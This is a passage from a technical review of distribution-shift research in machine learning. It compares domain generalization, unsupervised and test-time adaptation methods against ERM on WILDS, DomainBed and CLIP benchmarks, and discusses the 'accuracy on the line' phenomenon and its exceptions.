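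A small gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores does not show that a method works, because a model that does badly on both also has one. On the molecule dataset OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL scored 18.4 in distribution and 17.9 out of distribution, while ERM scored 27.8 and 27.2. The gaps are 0.5 and 0.6 points, so CORAL's lower out-of-distribution score comes entirely from fitting the task poorly.

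Sener and Koltun therefore minimize the penalty only among models that already minimize the training loss $L$:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} L(\theta').$$

Large networks can fit the training data in many ways, which leaves room to choose a solution with a low penalty. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the method limits how far each update $G_t$ may stray from the ordinary gradient:

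$$\big\|\mathbb E[G_t]-\nabla L(\theta_t)\big\|\le \frac{D}{\sqrt t}.$$

For each weight, the algorithm keeps the size of the ERM update and either keeps or reverses its direction, depending on the effect on the penalty and how well the update agrees with each domain's gradient. Early in training, the updates can reduce the penalty more. As the step number $t$ grows, the limit tightens and the updates approach those of ERM.

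The table shows the results of applying this to CORAL on seven WILDS datasets.

| Dataset | ERM, OOD | CORAL, OOD | Constrained CORAL, OOD | CORAL, ID | Constrained CORAL, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 43.5 | 48.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 | 18.4 | 28.3 |
| FMoW | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.6 |
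| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 75.4 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The constraint improved CORAL on every dataset. Sener and Koltun count six wins over ERM, but their table shows five, since ERM is 0.1 ahead on Amazon. The ERM scores match those of Koh and colleagues on six of the seven datasets, so Sener and Koltun probably did not retune ERM. Better tuning had already raised the scores of some WILDS baselines and might reduce these leads.

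The explanation accounts well for the molecule results, where fixing the poor fit recovered most of the performance CORAL had lost, but it does not account for the Camelyon17 results. CORAL already had a higher ID score than ERM on Camelyon17, and the constraint raised its OOD score by almost 16 points without changing its ID score. Either the new optimizer helped in some other way, or variation between runs on Camelyon17 exaggerated the gain.

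On DomainBed's seven datasets, constrained CORAL averaged 68.2% accuracy, against 67.5% for CORAL and 66.6% for ERM. The constraint also raised VREx from 65.6% to 67.7%, and more than half of that gain came from DomainNet, where penalties seem to slow training most. The comparison did not include ERM with weight averaging. With the constraint, each pass through the WILDS data took about 1.6 to 4.6 times as long as with ordinary CORAL, although Sener and Koltun gave every method the same total training time.

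Sener and Koltun acknowledge that the constraint cannot help when the best model for the source domains depends on a spurious feature. On Colored MNIST, the network that uses shape has a higher training error than the one that uses color, so the constraint excludes the shape-based network. Constrained CORAL scored only 52.5% on this dataset, one point above ordinary CORAL.

### Gains reported in 2025 and 2026

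Several recent papers report gains over ERM that are hard to interpret because of how the experiments were run. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports better results than ERM on all five real-image datasets in DomainBed, but with oracle selection, which uses target-domain data to choose the model. *Moment Alignment* (2025) also uses oracle selection for its main results and tries only five hyperparameter settings per method. It defends oracle selection on the grounds that few people would deploy a model without testing it on some target data. That is reasonable practical advice, but results that depend on target data do not test domain generalization.

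Weak baselines are another problem. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS accuracies of 83.8% for ERM and 86.4% for SAGM, which looks for flat regions of the loss, but ERM with SWAD had already reached 88.1% in 2021. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, whose gains appeared with a frozen network, the ERM baseline averaged only 62.2% on PACS.

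The most convincing recent gains when models are selected using only source data are on motor faults, in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. None of these recent results shows a specialized method beating ERM with weight averaging on DomainBed's images when both are tuned without target data.

### Conditions the wins share

In most of these experiments, the winning method corrected a specific weakness of ERM without knowing the target domain. Either fine-tuning had damaged good pretrained features, or the final weights depended too much on when training stopped. Penalties on domain differences helped more reliably when they did not interfere with learning the task and the training domains varied enough to expose the unstable feature.

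In other experiments, specialized methods needed information that pooled training data do not contain to beat standard training. Rebalancing requires labels for the right groups, and some methods perform better with metadata that describe each domain. This information helps only if it relates to what changes in the target domain, so the same method can do better than standard training on one dataset and worse on another.

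## Trials that give the learner unlabeled target data

On realistic shifts, specialized methods mostly fail to beat ERM even when they have unlabeled target data, although the data does bring a few clear gains. Lack of information about the target domain may still contribute to their poor results in domain generalization, since some of them, such as CORAL and domain-adversarial training, were designed for use with unlabeled target data. But if that were the main problem, these methods should beat ERM once they have the data.

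### Unlabeled data in WILDS

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. Camelyon17 gained about 600,000 images from the test hospital, and FMoW gained about 173,000 satellite images from the test period. iWildCam gained no unlabeled photographs from the test cameras, but it gained 819,000 from 3,215 other cameras.

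They compared ERM with three families of methods. One was feature matching, which included CORAL and domain-adversarial training. Another was self-training, in which the network labels the unlabeled examples and then trains on those "pseudo-labels". Pseudo-Label and FixMatch produce new pseudo-labels in every batch, and FixMatch also trains the network to make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy of an image as for a lightly altered one. Noisy Student first trains a teacher network fully on the source data, uses it to label the target data, and trains a student on both datasets. The student then becomes the next teacher.

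Self-supervised methods pretrain the network on the unlabeled data, then train it as usual on the source data. The image method, SwAV, trains the network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster. The text method, masked language modeling, trains it to fill in hidden words.

Sagawa and colleagues tried ten random settings per method and chose among them using WILDS's OOD validation data, so they used no target labels. Most methods that used unlabeled data got about twice as much computation as ERM. The table gives OOD scores on six datasets, in the same measures as before.

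| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 | PovertyMap | OGB-MolPCBA | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no augmentation | 30.6 | 33.7 | 70.8 | 0.50 | 28.3 | 54.2 |
| **ERM, same augmentation as the rest** | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 | 0.49 | – | – |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1 | 77.9 | 0.36 | 26.6 | 53.3 |
| Domain-adversarial | 31.9 | 34.6 | 68.4 | 0.33 | 20.4 | 53.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 30.3 | 33.7 | 67.7 | – | 19.7 | 52.3 |
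| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1 | 71.0 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 | 0.42 | 27.5 | – |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Masked language modeling | – | – | – | – | – | 53.9 |
| ERM with the true labels added | 44.0 | 58.7 | – | – | – | 56.4 |

ERM scores higher in 30 of the 35 comparisons made under equal augmentation across all eight datasets. Four of the five exceptions are Noisy Student and SwAV, each on FMoW and Camelyon17. The fifth is Pseudo-Label's 0.3-point lead on CivilComments, which is well within the variation between runs.

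Equal augmentation matters most on Camelyon17, where it raised ERM's score by 11.2 points without any unlabeled data. CORAL, which also used unlabeled images from the test hospital, scored 7 points higher than ERM without augmentation but 4 points lower than ERM with it. SwAV's advantage over ERM shrinks from 20.6 points to 9.4 when ERM is trained with the same augmentation.

Even those 9.4 points may not come from information about the test hospital. The Camelyon17 networks started from random weights, so SwAV was their only pretraining. Galstyan and colleagues did slightly better at the same hospital with ImageNet features and no unlabeled hospital images. Pretraining with SwAV on images from the source hospitals would help show whether the gain came from pretraining itself or from the test hospital's images, but Sagawa and colleagues used only one kind of unlabeled data per dataset.

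The last row of the table shows how much the extra data could have helped. On FMoW, adding the true labels raised ERM by 23.9 points, and Noisy Student gained about an eighth as much. On Amazon, the true labels added only 2.2 points, so the failure of the other methods there is less informative.

### The same methods on DomainNet

Sagawa and colleagues checked their implementations on DomainNet, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. ERM scored 35.9% on the sketches, and every method except CORAL (33.6%) did better. Pseudo-Label scored 36.1%, SwAV 38.2%, domain-adversarial training 39.4%, Noisy Student 39.7% and FixMatch 50.2%.

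Sagawa and colleagues tuned these models on labeled sketches, following common practice in domain adaptation. This is oracle selection, so the gains are not directly comparable with the WILDS results. Still, choosing among about ten settings is unlikely to explain FixMatch's 14-point lead over ERM. FixMatch probably benefited from the unlabeled sketches, but on Camelyon17 it scored 11 points below ERM. They suspect that constantly updating pseudo-labels hurts generalization, because Noisy Student updates them much more slowly and did better on both Camelyon17 and FMoW.

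### Tent: adapting during use

Test-time adaptation starts later, when a trained network is already in use and meets inputs from a new domain. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt the network using only those inputs, without the source data. Their method makes predictions more confident by reducing their entropy,

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions are more often correct.

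Tent changes only the normalization layers, which contain less than 1% of the network's weights. Such a layer rescales each feature $x$ in two steps:

$$\bar x=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad x'=\gamma\bar x+\beta.$$

Normally the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training data, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned weights. Suppose that a network trained on clear photographs receives a batch of 64 foggy ones. One update then works as follows:

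1. Tent replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ in each layer with values calculated from the foggy batch, which corrects for effects such as lower contrast.
2. The network predicts a class for each photograph. For one of them it gives "bus" a probability of 0.6 and "truck" 0.4, an entropy of 0.67.
3. Tent calculates how small changes to each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ would affect the average entropy of the batch.
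4. It moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy. If "bus" rose to 0.9, the entropy of that prediction would fall to 0.33.
5. The next batch passes through the updated network.

Step 4 raises the probability the network assigns to "bus" whether or not the vehicle is a bus, so the method relies on the network being right often enough for greater confidence to help.

On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images with artificial damage such as noise and blur, Tent reduced the error from 40.8% to 14.3%. Its first step, recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$, reduced the error to 17.3% on its own. On ImageNet-C, which applies similar damage to ImageNet photographs, the error was 49.9% with recalculated statistics alone and 44.0% with Tent.

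Tent did worse on a harder change of domain. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. A method that trained on labeled source and unlabeled target images together had an error of 38.7%.

### Collapse and the resetting baseline

A network that gave every image the same class with complete confidence would have zero entropy, so Tent's objective does not rule out useless solutions. Each update also changes the predictions used for the next one, so errors can build up. According to the survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), many later methods refine entropy minimization. One of them, EATA, skips uncertain predictions because adapting to them can hurt performance.

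*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) defines collapse as the point when an adapting network becomes less accurate than the same network without adaptation. Earlier tests were too short to reveal this reliably. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million damaged images each, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one kind of damage gradually gives way to another. They kept the difficulty constant within each stream, so harder images could not explain a fall in accuracy.

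The paper's own baseline, RDumb, adapts with the same entropy-based loss as EATA and resets the network to its original weights every 1,000 batches. ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the weights close to their original values. The table gives average accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50.

| Method | Earlier, shorter test | Long stream, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
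| Recalculated $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA was designed for long-term use and restores a few randomly chosen weights at every step, yet it also collapsed. Press and colleagues tested seven earlier methods that update weights. Averaged over all their benchmarks, six did worse than recalculating only $\mu$ and $\sigma$. EATA was the exception, but with a vision transformer it also collapsed on the medium stream, scoring 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

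Resetting works because networks adapt quickly and decline slowly. ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, so a network recovers soon after a reset. The interval between resets also made little difference. On separate kinds of damage used for tuning, accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for intervals from 500 to 2,000 batches. On the hard stream, however, RDumb left one of nine networks slightly less accurate than it was without adaptation (8.0% against 9.3%).

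The decline also occurs outside artificial damage, which is a narrow kind of shift. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found it on DomainNet and on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. It also found the decline in newer methods that use a slowly changing teacher network to keep adaptation stable. The paper's criticism of RDumb is that accuracy drops sharply after each reset. Its own method performed about as well as RDumb and does not require choosing a reset interval.

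### Learning how to adapt

Tent adapts a network that was never trained to adapt. Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, instead practice adaptation on the source domains. In each training step, their method (ARM) draws a batch of $K$ examples from one domain $z$, adapts the network to the inputs without looking at the labels, and then uses the labels to measure the loss of the adapted network:

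$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathbb E_z\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right],\qquad \theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

Here $g$ is the prediction network with weights $\theta$, and $h$ is the adaptation rule with weights $\phi$. Training improves both. In one version, ARM-CML, a second network summarizes each input as a vector, and the average of these vectors over the batch becomes an extra input to $g$. Another version, ARM-BN, recalculates the normalization statistics for each batch, as in Tent's first step, but also does this during training.

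Unlabeled target data helps when the right label depends on the domain. A handwritten character may be a "2" from one writer and an "a" from another, so a fixed rule will mislabel one of them. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, ARM labeled such a character "2" when it had two unlabeled samples from the writer, but correctly labeled it "a" when it had 50.

On FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, ARM-BN averaged 85.7% accuracy for new writers, compared with 80.1% for ERM. Accuracy for the worst writer was 72.6% with ARM-BN and 62.9% with ERM. Bai and colleagues found that target data did not help ERM on FEMNIST, but ARM could still improve on ERM because it can apply different rules to different writers.

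Domain labels contributed to the gain. When Zhang and colleagues trained ARM-CML on batches that mixed writers, its average accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.5%. However, they chose these tasks because adaptation seemed likely to help, and the datasets have dozens or hundreds of domains, compared with three to six in each DomainBed dataset.

In DomainBed, ARM-CML clearly beat ERM and every other method on Colored MNIST, but its average over all seven datasets was slightly below ERM's. The Colored MNIST result looks like a success against spurious correlation, but it probably has another cause. Unlabeled images reveal how color relates to shape. If color matches the label with probability $c$ and shape matches it with probability 0.75, then color and shape point to the same label with probability

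$$0.75\,c+0.25\,(1-c).$$

Color and shape agree on 70% of images in the domain where color is right 90% of the time, 65% where it is right 80% of the time, and 30% where it is right 10% of the time. When the 90% domain is hidden, the sources are the 80% and 10% domains. ARM can learn from them to follow color when color and shape mostly agree and to reverse it when they mostly disagree. This rule would score 90% on the hidden domain, while shape alone gives at most 75%.

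When the 10% domain is hidden, color and shape mostly agree in both source domains, so nothing in training teaches ARM the reversal. It would probably score about 10%, as ERM did when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested it. ARM's average across the three domains could then be as high as 60%, well above ERM's 51.5%, even though it would have failed in the domain that matters most for testing spurious correlation.

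### Vision-language models

Recent work often adapts models such as CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with short texts like "a photo of a dog". *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets, using the same models, texts and image alterations wherever possible. Eight methods adapt to one image at a time, using altered copies of it, and seven also learn from earlier images. The table shows some results for CLIP with a ResNet-50. A lower calibration error is better.

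| Method | Uses earlier images | Ten specialized datasets | Four shifted versions of ImageNet | Calibration error, specialized datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | – | 55.8 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| TPT (2022) | No | 57.8 | 43.8 | 11.3 |
| C-TPT | No | 57.4 | 42.7 | 6.6 |
| ZERO | No | 55.8 | 44.2 | – |
| TDA | Yes | 58.1 | 42.2 | 9.2 |
| BoostAdapter | Yes | 58.6 | 44.9 | 17.3 |
| ECALP | Yes | 59.4 | 42.5 | 32.2 |

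TPT, one of the first methods of this kind, adjusts the text prompt so that the model gives confident and consistent answers for altered copies of the image. No later single-image method beat it on the specialized datasets with this network. ECALP, the best method overall on those datasets, led TPT by 1.6 points, but its calibration error was almost six times that of unadapted CLIP, which makes its confidence a less reliable guide to when its answers need checking.

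Results also varied by model. On SigLIP, which resembles CLIP but has a different training loss, only TPT improved average accuracy on the specialized datasets, by 0.2 points. ZERO raised the average on the shifted ImageNet versions by 5.1 points, but over four fifths of that gain came from ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because image classifiers mislabel them. Models that were already fine-tuned gained less from adaptation, and some lost accuracy.

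Papers that introduce new methods report somewhat larger gains. In *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), StatA improved CLIP's average accuracy over 11 datasets by 3.1 to 5.4 points, depending on how many classes were present. When the most classes were present, nearly half of the total gain came from one satellite-image dataset, and accuracy fell by 2.2 points on both the aircraft and pet datasets. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.8% to 43.5%, even when images arrived one at a time. Adaptation can therefore help current models, but the gains are usually a few points and depend on the dataset.

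### Tuning without target labels

Adaptation adds settings, such as the learning rate and the number of updates, that researchers must choose without target labels. DomainBed's three selection rules are designed for choosing a network before it goes into use, but adaptation keeps changing the network during use. A learning rate that looks best on the first hundred batches may cause a collapse later.

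Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared ten methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) and concluded that the dependence between batches makes model selection extremely difficult. They also found that results vary greatly with the pretrained network. Even when they tuned with target labels, no method could handle all the common kinds of shift, so poor tuning is only part of the problem.

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), selection rules that avoid target labels often performed much worse than oracle selection and also changed how the methods ranked. MEMO, which adapts to each image separately and then returns to the original weights, was much less sensitive to the choice of rule. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 59.3% and 61.3% under every rule, compared with 53.6% without adaptation.

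*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing settings on held-out types of image corruption, then using them unchanged on other datasets. It found that, with good tuning, very simple methods can match sophisticated ones. Press and colleagues also chose RDumb's reset interval on separate types of corruption. This approach requires some idea of what the target shift will look like, as does validation on other unseen domains.

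Some of the conditions are outside the researcher's control. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's performance on CIFAR-10-C varied considerably for batches of 1 to 16 images and much less for larger ones. Speed also matters if new inputs keep arriving while the network adapts. When *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* accounted for adaptation time, SHOT, a fast method from 2020, beat SAR, a slower one from 2023.

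Some researchers now allow a few target labels. During use, *WISE-ATTA* (2026) chooses which batches receive the limited number of labels. Changing its batch-selection settings changed its average error by at most half a point, although one variant using a vision transformer still misclassified 71% of ImageNet-A images.

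## Measurements across many models: accuracy before and after a shift

On many datasets, a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts its accuracy on shifted data almost exactly, even across very different kinds of model. Researchers test for this by training hundreds or thousands of models and plotting the two accuracies against each other. The pattern, known as accuracy on the line, would help explain why specialized methods and ERM so often tie. Later studies found real data on which the relation weakens or reverses. Some researchers also doubt that datasets with this pattern can test robustness to spurious correlations.

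### The line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbors and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested each model on fresh data from its training distribution and on shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data. The table shows some of the results. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

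| Training data | Change in the test data | $R^2$ | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New images, collected in nearly the same way (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images taken from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | New images, collected in nearly the same way (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects, computer-generated images | Lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
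| FMoW | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | Camera | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Camera | 0.536 | 63 |

The points fall on a line only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, so Miller and colleagues convert it with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The line is then

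$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+b.$$

On CIFAR-10, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data moved models along the line but not off it, even when they were trained on only 1% of the data.

The line usually lies well below y = x, so models still lose accuracy under the shift. Classical theory only bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of the distance between the two distributions. This bound cannot explain why the loss is so regular.

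### Where the line is missing

Camelyon17 is the clearest exception. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging over ten training runs per model, but strong data augmentation reduced it.

Some artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images also breaks the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each pixel independently, $R^2$ fell to 0.44. It was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that neighboring pixels changed together. They chose this test because of a simple theory of when a line should appear.

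### A Gaussian account

Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions:

$$x\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\ \sigma^2 I).$$

The shift changes the mean and the spread:

$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma,$$

where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and $\theta$ can also have length 1 without changing any prediction. Its ID accuracy is $\Phi(\theta^\top\mu/\sigma)$. Replacing $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with their shifted values gives

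$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta^\top\Delta.$$

Two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can therefore differ in OOD accuracy only through $\theta^\top\Delta$. In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so $\theta^\top\Delta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size. Miller and colleagues simulated $d=100{,}000$, where $1/\sqrt d$ is about 0.003, so all the classifiers lie close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. With their values of $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy scores about 87.5% after the shift, and one with 80% scores about 72%.

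The result depends on choosing $\theta$ without information about $\Delta$. A domain generalization method would need such information to rise above the line, and it might get it from the differences between source domains. If hospitals differ mainly in stain color, three training hospitals give some information about how a fourth will differ, but the domain labels don't help if the new hospital differs in an unrelated direction. In this model, a spurious correlation that reverses is a shift directly opposite to the features that classifiers use, which a random $\Delta$ almost never produces.

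### Effective robustness

In a 2020 study of ImageNet models, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues proposed measuring robustness relative to such a line. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its OOD accuracy minus the accuracy that the line predicts:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))+b\big).$$

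Here $a$ and $b$ come from a set of ordinary models. The table applies the formula to four invented models for a two-class task, using $a=0.7$ and $b=0$.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 0 |
| ERM with better training | 97.0 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 0 |
| A penalty method | 92.0 | 86.0 | 83.7 | +2.3 |
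| ERM, guessing on 40% of inputs | 77.0 | 72.5 | 69.7 | +2.8 |

The better-trained model is the most accurate in the new domain but has no effective robustness. The penalty method has some, but either of the first two models would be a better choice for the new domain. Miller and colleagues point out that random guessing can put a model above the line, as in the last row. Effective robustness is therefore useful for studying why a model does well, but a method also needs high OOD accuracy to be worth using. The domain penalties in the targeted-augmentation experiments mostly had some effective robustness but low OOD accuracy.

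Taori and colleagues found that ImageNet models also fall along a line when their ImageNet accuracy is plotted against their accuracy on tests such as ObjectNet, another set of object photographs. Drawing on that study, DomainBed and WILDS, Miller and colleagues report that many interventions, including adversarial training, data augmentation and distributionally robust optimization, did not improve on ERM for ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and FMoW. Pretraining on other data can help more. For example, CLIP without fine-tuning was slightly more accurate after the shift than the line for CIFAR-10 predicts.

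If every available algorithm stays on the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, the training objective can change OOD accuracy only by changing ID accuracy. A penalty would then have no effect on OOD accuracy if it left ID accuracy unchanged, and would reduce OOD accuracy if it reduced ID accuracy. Training-domain validation would also be the right way to select a model, because the best model on the source would be the best on the target. This fits the DomainBed results on VLCS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, where oracle selection barely improved ERM.

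However, a line fitted to existing models cannot prove that a new algorithm will stay on it. Most of the models in these plots came from standard training on a single distribution, without domain labels. Even an $R^2$ of 0.99 leaves room for small gains. If OOD accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, the typical distance from the line is $0.5\sqrt{1-0.99}=0.05$, or about 1.4 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. That is close to CORAL's 1.3-point lead over ERM on DomainBed's real images. The line is therefore good evidence against large gains on these shifts, but not against gains as small as the ones in dispute.

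### Inverse correlations in real data

Colored MNIST is designed to make color helpful only in the source domains, so models with higher accuracy before the shift can have lower accuracy after it. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern in data not designed to produce it.

In one study, researchers took ten networks that the creators of WILDS had trained on Camelyon17, froze the features and retrained the last layer for one to ten passes through the data. Using ten random seeds for each network and number of passes gave 1,000 ERM models. For nearly every set of frozen features, longer retraining slightly raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy at the test hospital.

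The ID accuracies fell in a narrow range, so they also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed each classifier to rely on different features. These models covered a much wider range. In some groups, OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy and then fell, so the best model for the new hospital was not the best one on the source hospitals.

The reversal is easy to miss. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ERM models retrained for ten passes and combined all ten groups, they saw a vertical band of models with similar ID accuracies and widely varying OOD accuracies. Wenzel and colleagues had reported that pattern in an earlier large study and found no inverse correlations. Choosing each method's model by ID accuracy also hides the reversal, because it discards the models that give up some ID accuracy for better OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of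 Spawrious, which reported no relation between ID and OOD accuracy after tuning every method for ID accuracy.

Four of five further datasets also showed inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy to some extent. On Waterbirds and on WildTime-arXiv, a benchmark for shifts over time, the training epoch with the highest ID accuracy was often not the one with the highest OOD accuracy. Some methods also had higher ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy than others. These runs used ordinary training and simple techniques such as class balancing, without the diversity penalty, so the penalty cannot have caused the pattern.

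Teney and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, adding a spurious feature can lower the ID error and raise the OOD error if that feature changes enough. They say they cannot estimate how common such cases are. The link between bird and background in Waterbirds is artificial, and the ERM trend on Camelyon17 covers a small range of ID accuracies. On Camelyon17, methods that use task knowledge have exceeded both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy in these experiments, so the trade-off there is not a fixed limit.

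### A reversal caused by label noise

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, find that fitting wrong labels can turn the positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy into a negative one. They trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until the networks fitted every training example, and varied the share of wrong labels. The OOD test set had correct labels and a weaker link between color and label. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but lower OOD accuracy when more were.

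They then trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which region predicted the type of land use, adding label noise with probability 0.5.

| Training data | Fit to the training data | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Perfect | Positive |
| Noisy labels | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy labels | Imperfect, for example after early stopping | Positive, but weaker |

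Further experiments showed that the spurious correlation was necessary for the reversal, but the networks also had to memorize wrong labels.

A linear model explains why memorizing matters. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to put weight on irrelevant features that happen to distinguish that example. Suppose it uses $k$ such features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. In the new domain, each feature shifts independently with a spread of $\sigma$, and the average shift works against the classifier with strength $\gamma$. If $C$ is the highest score that the classifier gives to any positive example, and $C\le k\tau\gamma$, then the shift makes it misclassify such an example with probability at least

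$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{k\,(\tau\gamma-C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right).$$

With $\tau=M=\sigma=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and $C=5$, this is about 46% for 20 irrelevant features and over 99.9% for 100. The harmful shifts add up, while the random differences between features partly cancel.

More training data can make the problem worse because, at a fixed noise rate, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In the linear experiments, adding data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when labels were noisy. However, a noise probability of 0.5 is extreme for a curated dataset, and early stopping was enough to restore the positive correlation on FMoW. The experiments therefore show that noisy labels can break the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but not that this often happens in practice.

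### Are the benchmarks misspecified?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the line appears because the benchmarks lack shifts in which spurious correlations do harm. On such a benchmark, a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well, so ERM comes out ahead without having to avoid the spurious ones. Many researchers instead take the line as evidence that spurious correlations do little harm in practice.

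They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition in words. The spurious correlation must either reverse in the new domain or become a weak enough signal relative to the noise.

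Colored MNIST gives a simple illustration. In its usual source domains, the color network scores 85% and the shape network 75%. If color agrees with the label in a share $c$ of the target images, the two networks score $c$ and 75% there:

| Agreement of color in the target | Color network | Shape network | Better network in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 75 | Color |
| 70% | 70 | 75 | Shape |
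| 10% | 10 | 75 | Shape |

At 80%, color has become less reliable, but a model that uses this spurious feature still scores higher on the benchmark than one that doesn't. The dataset can expose the problem only if $c$ falls below 75%, so a weaker correlation in the target is not enough by itself.

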